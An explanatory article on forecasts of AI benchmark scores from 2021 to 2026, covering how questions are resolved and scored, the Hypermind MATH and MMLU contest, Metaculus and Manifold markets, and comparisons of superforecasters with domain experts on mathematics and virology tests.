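# Forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2024 to 2026, and how they turned out

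## How benchmark scores are forecast and how the forecasts are judged

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, usually by the percentage of tasks a system solves. Companies publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, and researchers use the rise in the best score as a rough gauge of how fast AI is progressing. Since 2021, several organisations have also asked people to forecast, months or years ahead, what the best score on a particular benchmark will be on a particular date. Some of the forecasters work in AI. Others have a record of accurate predictions about world politics but no special knowledge of computing, and many are volunteers who found a survey online.

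Most predictions about AI are hard to check because people disagree about what would count as, for example, "human-level" AI. A benchmark forecast gives a specific score for a specific date, so anyone can later compare it with the result. The value of that comparison still depends a good deal on how the organisers worded the question and on the formula used to judge a miss of, say, 15 points.

### What a benchmark question consists of

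For example, in the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked participants to predict the best score on Cybench by 31 December 2025. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional competitions. Most of the question's detailed rules concern which systems count.

The betting site Manifold ran a market on the same question, titled *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* Under its rules, an AI system counted only if it had no unfair advantage over the human teams, such as internet access that the humans lacked. The computing power for a task could cost no more than paying a person to do it equally well. A system could submit up to ten answers per task, since competition teams can generally submit more than once. If a model had been trained on the tasks and scored substantially higher as a result,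 the organisers would adjust or disqualify the score.

The number of attempts allowed can matter as much as the choice of test. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) accepted a run of 128 attempts per task on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, because the run cost less than the human equivalent. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, they accepted only a single attempt, because a working engineer has no hidden tests for picking the best of several answers. They therefore did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, which was a best-of-five figure.

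Judging a forecast also requires choosing whose measurement to use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) documents cases in which independent testers found lower scores than developers reported. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3, while the best figure from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, was 18.7%. The survey gave respondents OpenAI's figure as the starting point, but the organisers used Epoch AI's measurements for the result. This switch alone could cancel some of the rise that respondents expected.

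Some benchmarks change while a question about them is open. The organisers of the Cybench question tied it to the benchmark's 40 tasks as of August 2024. Other questions allow for updates. Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, an updated version of comparable difficulty replaces the old one. That rule became relevant in June 2026, when Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, changes its problem set by design, so a model's score can fall from one quarter to the next even if the model stays the same.

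A question's resolution is the official decision on its answer. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they can. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Metaculus scores neither kind, which is fair to the forecasters but leaves some awkward cases out of the record.

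### The tests that recur

Four of the measures that come up most often are percentages:

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 programming problems from real GitHub issues in Python projects, which human annotators checked and which automatic tests grade.
- FrontierMath: several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours and some of which would take days, with answers that a program can check.
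- GPQA Diamond: multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, which their writers meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine.
- Humanity's Last Exam: questions from experts across many academic subjects, chosen to be hard for AI systems.

The other two have no ceiling at 100%:

- METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, either 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.)
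- The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI: Epoch AI's single score per model, which combines results from many benchmarks.

### Surveys, panels and platforms

A one-off survey records opinion at one moment. The AI 2025 survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. They already followed AI closely enough to want to take part, so they were not a representative sample of the profession. OpenAI announced o3 midway through the seven weeks, so early and late respondents had different information, though this let the organisers compare the two groups. The same organisers opened a new survey for 2026.

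A repeated panel surveys the same people more than once. The main one is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys monthly. It has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who either finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or were top performers on the public site Good Judgment Open. Both records come from geopolitics, so whether the skill carries over to AI benchmarks has to be judged from their AI forecasts.

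Researchers can ask a panel about the same subject again to see whether its members have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with AI timelines in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, based on a survey wave in April and May 2026. Researchers can also identify the members who did best on early questions and look at what those members expect next.

On a forecasting platform, anyone can make a forecast and revise it until the question closes. Metaculus asks users directly for probabilities and pools them into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It hides this median when a question first opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones.

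Manifold is a true market, but its users bet with mana, a play currency they cannot exchange for cash, according to Manifold's *FAQ*. Suppose a share costs 0.50 mana and pays 1 mana if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to gain 0.10 mana per share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. The market's probability is the price at which traders no longer expect to profit. For benchmark questions, Manifold usually splits the possible scores into ranges and lets people bet on each.

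The number of people behind a platform forecast can be very small. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had 15 forecasters at one point. Users also keep revising their predictions, so a platform's forecast means little without a date. By 30 December, a day before that question's deadline, anyone could look up the answer on a leaderboard.

### One number for a group, and a range around it

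The usual way to combine many answers is to take their median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted, or the average of the middle two if the count is even. A few extreme guesses barely change it. In the AI 2025 survey, each person's central estimate was already a median (the score they thought as likely to be too high as too low). The group forecast was the median of those medians, as defined in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. On Manifold, the median has to be worked out from the probabilities traders give to ranges of scores. If they put 40% on scores below 50% and another 30% on scores from 50% to 60%, the median lies a third of the way into the second range, at roughly 53%.

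Pooling forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that all the forecasters share. Metaculus notes this limit when it explains why crowds do well.

A central estimate alone leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Surveys therefore often ask for an 80% credible interval, a range from $L$ to $U$ that the forecaster believes has an 80% chance of containing the result. Coverage is the share of intervals that did contain it:

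$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of intervals with } L \le \text{result} \le U}{\text{number of intervals}}$$

Over many questions, a forecaster with well-judged 80% intervals should have coverage near 80%. Much less suggests overconfidence, and much more suggests that the ranges were wider than they needed to be. (Metaculus uses "coverage" for something unrelated, the share of a question's lifetime during which a user had a forecast standing.)

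Coverage on a single question is weaker evidence of calibration than coverage across many questions. In the AI 2025 survey, 130 people gave usable intervals for Cybench, and 70% of those intervals contained the result. But all 130 were judged against the same outcome. If Cybench scores had been somewhat lower, many of the misses would have been hits, even with the same forecasts. The 80% standard applies across questions, and most groups have answered only a handful of benchmark questions that have resolved.

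Some questions call for a probability in place of a score: will any system pass 50% by December? For these the standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021.

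Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If a forecaster's true belief is $q$ and she reports $p$, her expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest exactly when $p = q$, so both exaggerating and hedging make it worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how harshly this rule treats false certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to a forecaster's score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

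### How large a miss is

For forecasts of a score, the simplest measure is the signed error:

$$\text{signed error} = \text{result} - \text{forecast}$$

A positive error means that progress outran the forecast. The weakness of this measure is that 15 points can be a small slip or a large one, depending on how much movement the forecaster expected. The gain ratio takes that into account:

$$\text{gain ratio} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{start}}{\text{forecast} - \text{start}}$$

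Suppose the best score on a test is 20%, the median forecast for the end of next year is 50%, and the result is 65%. The signed error is +15 points. The score rose 45 points, 1.5 times the 30 points that forecasters expected, so the gain ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 would mean that they overestimated progress.

The gain ratio is unreliable when the starting score is wrong or disputed. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey were told that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%, unknown to the organisers. A respondent who forecast 65% therefore thought she was predicting a rise of 30 points, when the rise from 45% was only 20. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's later table of results lists o3's 71.7% beside the starting score of 55%, although Binksmith and colleagues had refused to count the o3 score. The ratio differs considerably depending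 on which of the two is used as the start. It also becomes erratic when the forecast is close to the starting score, because the denominator is then nearly zero.

Near the top of the scale, percentage points themselves mislead. A system that goes from 50% to 65% has gained 15 points and cut its failures by less than a third, from 50 in a hundred to 35. Going from 85% to 95% is a gain of only 10 points, but it removes two failures out of every three. Log-odds capture the difference. For a score $s$, written as a fraction,

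$$\text{log-odds}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

On this scale, the step from 50% to 65% is 0.62 and the step from 85% to 95% is 1.21, almost twice as large. The choice of scale can change how accurate a forecast looks. If the invented test had a start of 80%, a forecast of 90% and a result of 95%, the gain ratio in points would still be 1.5, but in log-odds it would be 1.9, compared with 1.45 for the original example.

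Log-odds can mislead because they assume that a score of 100% is possible. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, a system that answers everything correctly will score around 90%, but log-odds will treat the missing 10% as a large amount of progress still to be made. When scores cluster just below such a limit, they no longer distinguish one system from another, which researchers call saturation. A forecast made shortly before saturation can't be much too low, whatever the forecaster believed about AI. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so forecast errors are better measured as a factor than in hours.

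### Why several misses may count as one

Suppose a group forecasts five benchmarks for the same December and all five forecasts are too low. If the group had no bias and the errors were independent, all five would be in the same direction only one time in sixteen. That looks like decent evidence that the group tends to underestimate.

The errors are not independent, however. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. One strong release can raise the best score on most benchmarks within weeks, and a year of slow progress keeps them all lower. Forecasters also link their answers. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she derives several benchmark forecasts from a single forecast of the ECI. If that forecast is too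 low, the others will tend to be too low as well.

A standard formula gives a sense of the damage. When $n$ errors are equally variable and each pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is about as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure, though not a wild one), that comes to about 1.5. More respondents do not help much either, because 400 people who read the same starting scores and missed the same model release have largely made one mistake together. Metaculus allows for this in its tournaments, where it typically changes a question's weight if the question is highly correlated with others. Evidence of a lasting bias has to come mostly from different years, and for benchmark forecasts there are not many of those yet.

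## Forecasting contests on MATH and MMLU, and the forecasts for 2024

The belief that forecasters underestimate AI benchmark scores comes largely from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. Its first forecasts were for June 2022. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7%, but the actual best was 50.3%. Forecasts that people made after seeing that result were much closer, and some were too high.

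### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest through Hypermind, a company whose forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. He described the first forecasts on his blog, Bounded Regret, in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021). Two of the six questions were about computing power, such as how the largest Chinese machine-learning experiment would compare with the largest American one. The other four asked for the best score on a benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

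- MATH: problems from contests for strong high-school students, with free-form answers. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. Guessing gives about 25%, and an expert in each subject would get about 90%.
- CIFAR-10 robust accuracy: classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system.
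- Something Something v2: recognising actions in short video clips.

A score counted if it appeared in a published paper or on a laboratory's official channel, even if the public had no access to the model. Systems could not train on MATH's test problems or on any MMLU data. Metaculus copied these rules when it opened its own versions of the two questions in 2022, and its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* quotes the MMLU rules in full.

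Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, split over the four target dates, with more money for the later ones. About 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per forecast. Entries closed at the end of September 2021. Participants gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check their intervals as well as their central estimates.

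The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, thought the predicted progress was fast. He had expected the problems to stay hard for some years, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### The miss of June 2022

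A year later, Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the group's 90% credible intervals. On MATH, the forecasters expected a rise of 5.8 points and the score rose by 43.4, a gain ratio of 7.5. The ratio is 3.9 in log-odds, which is still a very bad miss. The score was already close to the 52% that they had forecast for 2025, three years later.

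Almost all of the error in the MATH forecast came from one model, Google's Minerva. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, which Steinhardt understood to be a coincidence. The best score until then had been about 7%. If Google had published Minerva a day later, the official result would have been slightly below the forecast.

Google built Minerva by training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, further on scientific papers and on web pages that kept their mathematical notation, which earlier datasets often filtered out. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, produced many solutions to each problem, and gave the most common answer. Choosing the most common answer added almost 17 points to its score, which would otherwise have been around 33%. Planned Obsolescence notes that the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely, so their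 forecasts would have been far too low even without those extra points.

The forecasters had little evidence to work from in 2021. According to a reader who commented on Steinhardt's review, the only published MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step reasoning or voting. The reader argued that the intervals should have been wider because hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on the test. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. The reader's reasoning seems sound to me, though the reader admitted to making the point in hindsight.

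On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, already above the forecast, and its Chinchilla reached 67.5% the following March. The gain ratio is 1.8 when measured from GPT-3's 43.9% with a few worked examples in its prompt, but 4.3 when measured from the 53.9% that the MMLU leaderboard listed for a fine-tuned version.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later helped run the AI 2025 survey, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he thought the limit made little difference, and he called his own prediction quite poor.

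Outside the contest, Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software without the limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50% by then, so better pay and better software would probably not have corrected the 2022 forecast.

In 2023 the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded from the miss and a survey by the research group AI Impacts that most people in 2021 had severely underestimated progress in language models. In the mid-2022 survey, machine-learning experts expected some language milestones to take years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached several of them within months, including writing a high-school history essay.

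The claim is well supported for language models but weaker for AI forecasts in general, because the same contest's forecasts were close on video and slightly too optimistic about robustness to altered images. A 2021 analysis of AI questions on Metaculus also found weak, inconclusive evidence that the site's users expected more progress than occurred. Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the contestants, but he had no forecasts from such researchers to test this.

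### Whether the error shrank in 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) describes how he and his research group made them in about an hour. For MATH, they listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed that these would add around 21 points. They also extrapolated the rise since March 2021, about 2.9 points a month, which gave 85%, or 71% if progress slowed to 60% of that rate. They put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. Steinhardt first chose a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because Metaculus was at 74%, so his forecast is not independent of Metaculus's.

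*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported best scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The table compares these with the median forecasts from July 2022 and gives gain ratios measured from the June 2022 scores.

| Test | Forecaster | Forecast | Signed error (points) | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Hypermind | 64.1% | +5.5 | 1.40 |
| MATH | Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 0.85 |
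| MATH | Metaculus | 74% | −4.4 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | Hypermind | 72.5% | +13.9 | 3.78 |
| MMLU | Steinhardt | 82% | +4.4 | 1.30 |

Hypermind's error on MATH fell from 37.6 points to 5.5, but its error on MMLU grew from 10.4 points to 13.9. The company kept its questions open until mid-August, but the MMLU result was still far outside its final distribution.

The second MMLU miss is harder to excuse than the first. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects, and Steinhardt calculated that a model with the better of the two scores in each area would already reach 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was lower than that, which he pointed out publicly in July, while people could still change their forecasts. A contestant suggested afterwards that Hypermind's display of the current best score had drawn less informed people towards it. Another reader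 wondered whether old forecasts from 2021 were still in the average.

The 86.4% on MMLU was GPT-4's score. At least one contestant skipped the MMLU question because they had known that score many months before the public did. Some of the progress that looks unpredictable in these contests had already been made inside a company but not yet announced.

The MATH result came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions in separate steps. The paper also described a method for choosing among many solutions, which added about 10 points, but the researchers had trained it on data that the forecasting question's rules excluded. If those points had counted, Steinhardt's and Metaculus' forecasts would have been too low instead of too high, so the direction of a four-point error doesn't mean much.

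On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), the final median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%, further from the actual score than the July 2022 median. That score was just below the lower quartile of 70.7%.

Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had and that Hypermind had done worst. He placed the experts and superforecasters of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in between, though that tournament had asked about 2024. When he checked his own reasoning, he found that he had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data.

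The warning from 2022 probably helped, since Steinhardt wrote in his forecast that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps adjust upwards. But forecasting had also become easier, because by July 2022 there was a method that worked on MATH and a list of obvious ways to improve it, neither of which the 2021 forecasters had.

### The forecasts for 2024

*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay from August 2024, compared the original Hypermind forecasts for June 2024 with public leaderboards. The best scores were 87.9% on MATH and 90.0% on MMLU, according to the writer's reading of the leaderboards, which is not an official resolution. Metaculus' MATH page gave a result only for 2023, and the question was still unresolved after it closed in June 2025.

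| Test | Forecaster and date | Starting score | Forecast for June 2024 | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Hypermind, 2021 | 6.9% | 31% | 3.36 |
| MATH | Steinhardt, 2022 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 1.24 |
| MATH | Metaculus, July 2022 | 50.3% | 83% | 1.15 |
| MATH | Metaculus, August 2023 | 69.6% | 88.9% | 0.95 |
| MMLU | Hypermind, 2021 | 43.9% | 68% | 1.91 |
| MMLU | Metaculus, July 2022 | 67.5% | 88% | 1.10 |
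| MMLU | Metaculus, August 2023 | 86.4% | 90.2% | 0.95 |

The Metaculus forecasts of July 2022 are the most informative here. They were made two years ahead, before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and were too low by only 5 points on MATH and 2 on MMLU. This is evidence against the idea that everyone kept underestimating language models by a wide margin. The forecasts of August 2023 were even closer, but MMLU scores had little room left to rise, since the best was already 86.4% and experts get about 90%.

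The 2021 contestants were too optimistic about the other two tests. They expected 81% on the altered images and 83% on the video clips, but the results were 73.7% and 77.5%. One possible reason, given in the essay, is that researchers moved from images and video to language models after 2021. The leading video system had 6 billion parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. If this shift explains the results, the forecasters' error came partly from misjudging where money and effort would go.

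In August 2023 a paper reported a MATH score of 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One commenter on Steinhardt's review said such scores should not count, because the original contests ban calculators and a short script can try every answer to some of the problems. Another could find no such ban in the Metaculus rules. The 2024 score of 87.9% came from GPT-4 Turbo working inside an added structure, and it is unclear whether it would have counted if tools were banned.

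Barnett (2021) posed the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* to Metaculus users in December 2021, and it officially resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024. Metaculus lists a final median of 95.05% from 75 forecasters, with quartiles of 92.9% and 97.2%. The median was very close to the result, but OpenAI had announced a score of about 95% for its o1 model in September 2024, months before the question closed.

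A better test is an older forecast, the Metaculus median from July 2022, which put the best MATH score in June 2025 at 88%. The best score passed that at least six months early, and by the end of 2024 o1 was scoring about 95%. Measured from Minerva's 50.3%, the actual gain was about 1.2 times the forecast gain, or 1.5 times in log-odds. Hypermind's forecast for June 2025, 52%, was too low by at least 43 points.

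## Superforecasters and domain experts on mathematics and virology tests

The Hypermind contest and its successors compared a paid crowd, Metaculus users and one research group, but they did not compare people with a forecasting record to domain experts under the same rules. The Forecasting Research Institute has done so in two studies whose AI questions now have answers. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the results that AI systems later achieved in mathematics and reading, though both groups put every result below 50%. In a 2025 study, both biologists and superforecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025.

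### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It focused mainly on global disasters from nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, some as far off as 2100. Because nobody can check such forecasts for decades, the organisers also asked questions that would be settled within a few years. They hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately held any particular view of the distant future. Some of these short-term questions were about AI benchmarks.

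*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, where they discussed the questions and could revise their answers. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Nobody could change a forecast after 31 October.

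The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable once the answers were known. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts, and earned more for predicting them well. The rewards for benchmark forecasts therefore depended on actual results, unlike those for forecasts about 2100. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

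The debate was less consistent than the design suggests. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. A participant recalled in the same comments that he spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he no longer remembered the details well. His team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames.

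Google published Minerva at the end of June 2022, so participants, unlike the 2021 contestants, had four months to take its MATH score into account when answering the mathematics question.

### The odds they gave to four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome in four cases. These concern MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

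| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold level by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

These percentages are easy to misread, because a low one doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster was surprised or far off. Each is the share of a forecaster's belief that she placed on the range of scores where the result fell. If she divides the scale from 0% to 100% into ten equal ranges and gives each a 10% chance, she will have assigned 10% to the outcome whatever happens, and it would be unfair to call her surprised. Another forecaster might put 60% on scores from 70% to 80% and 15% on scores from 80% to 90%. If the result is 81%, he has assigned only 15% to the outcome, though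 his central estimate was just a few points out.

The 9.3% figure for MATH does not by itself show that the superforecasters made a bad forecast, or how many points they missed by. The olympiad figure is easier to interpret because participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen as early as it did.

Even a 2.3% forecast for something that then happened is, on its own, weak evidence of poor forecasting. Events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries, so a tournament with 172 questions could easily include a few. The resolved questions of this kind are also a biased sample, because a question about the year of an achievement can resolve by 2025 only if the achievement has happened by then. If AI falls behind the forecasts on a similar question, the question stays open and does not yet count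 as an overestimate.

Comparing the groups avoids some of these problems, because both faced the same ranges and the same results. On all four questions, the experts gave the outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and assume the four results were independent, we can multiply the ratios in the table to find that the results together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

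That number is much too high because the results were far from independent. Better language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and skill at mathematics problems also helps at the olympiad. If all four results count as one piece of evidence of average strength, the ratio is only about 3. The correction formula from the first section, with a correlation of 0.6 (again an invented figure), gives a ratio between 4 and 5. This favours the experts' view of AI progress, but someone with good reason to trust superforecasters could still attribute the difference to luck.

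The number of experts was also small. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that 88 superforecasters but only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk. If a similar number of experts answered the benchmark questions, replacing a few of them could have noticeably changed the experts' figures.

Both groups had enough public information to do better. The Metaculus forecasts made in July 2022 for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2024 were only a few points too low.

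### Equal accuracy over all 38 questions

Despite the experts' lead on AI, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field had nearly the same accuracy across the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the median participant and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

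The two findings are consistent because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. The others covered topics such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. Many were about rare events that did not happen, and nearly everyone scores well on those. Suppose, using invented margins, that the experts led by 0.5 standard deviations on each AI question and trailed by 0.06 on each of the other 34. Their average would be about level with the superforecasters', even though they were clearly better on AI.

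Both groups were too optimistic on two questions about climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer to the actual results than the experts did. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

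A difference that is not statistically significant also does not prove that two groups are equal. With 38 questions, several of them related, the test could easily miss a modest advantage for either group. The tie is good evidence that neither group was far better at short-term forecasting in general. It is little help in deciding which group to believe on an AI benchmark, for which the four results are more relevant, though few.

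The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on these questions by 2025 and their estimates of the various risks for 2100, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about the future as the less accurate ones.

### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. These specialists knew the subject of the test, whereas the tournament's experts on AI questions were people who studied AI. Of the 46 specialists, 78% held a doctorate and 27 had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work. The participants included faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks.

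One forecasting question was when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In this written test, test-takers troubleshoot experiments by identifying what has probably gone wrong and what the researcher should do about it. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Images are essential to 172 of the questions, and experts answered 21.1% of the other 107 correctly.

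An average expert's score is therefore quite a low bar. The forecasts concerned a higher one, the score of the best of five teams. It is higher because team members could pool their knowledge and the researchers picked the strongest team.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent, among experts and superforecasters combined, did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a virology test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how teams of virologists performed. They found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team as of April 2025, only months after the respondents had answered.

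Part of the error may have come from misjudging how well the virologists would score. The researchers measured the teams' scores after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to guess how well the best virologists would do as well as how fast AI would improve. Someone who expected a top team to score 80% would have put the date far too late even with an accurate view of AI. The published medians don't show how much of the error came from each mistake.

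As with the olympiad, the results so far are biased towards early successes. The researchers asked respondents about thirteen things AI might become able to do, and most experts expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. One has clearly arrived, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models* lists another, strong performance on long written answers about biological risk, as probably achieved. The rest could still take longer than people expected. An early surprise is more likely with thirteen forecasts than with one, but a surprise within months is hard to explain if the typical forecast was for the 2030s and forecasters had spread their probabilities sensibly.

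The study provides fairly good evidence that knowing virology did not keep people from underestimating AI on a virology test. The institute's overview puts both groups' expectations at 2030 or later and reports no advantage for the biologists. The biologists knew what made the questions hard for a person, but that may be a poor guide to what makes them hard for a language model.

### Why superforecasters gave AI lower odds

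One possible reason for the gap in 2022 is that the tournament attracted experts who already worried about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. People who fear powerful AI may expect it soon, which would have made them look well informed when progress was fast.

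Little evidence supports this. If worry had driven the short-term forecasts, the most worried participants should have expected far more progress than the least worried. The tournament's report found surprisingly high agreement between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people who took AI risk most seriously made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These findings do not rule out selection, because agreement across 45 indicators could still hide a difference on three or four benchmarks.

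A more innocent selection effect is also possible. Experts who volunteered for months of argument about AI and did not drop out, as half did, may simply have followed the field more closely than their colleagues. One commenter on the tournament thought they were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and suggested testing participants' personalities to check. In either case, the tournament's experts would be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general would have said.

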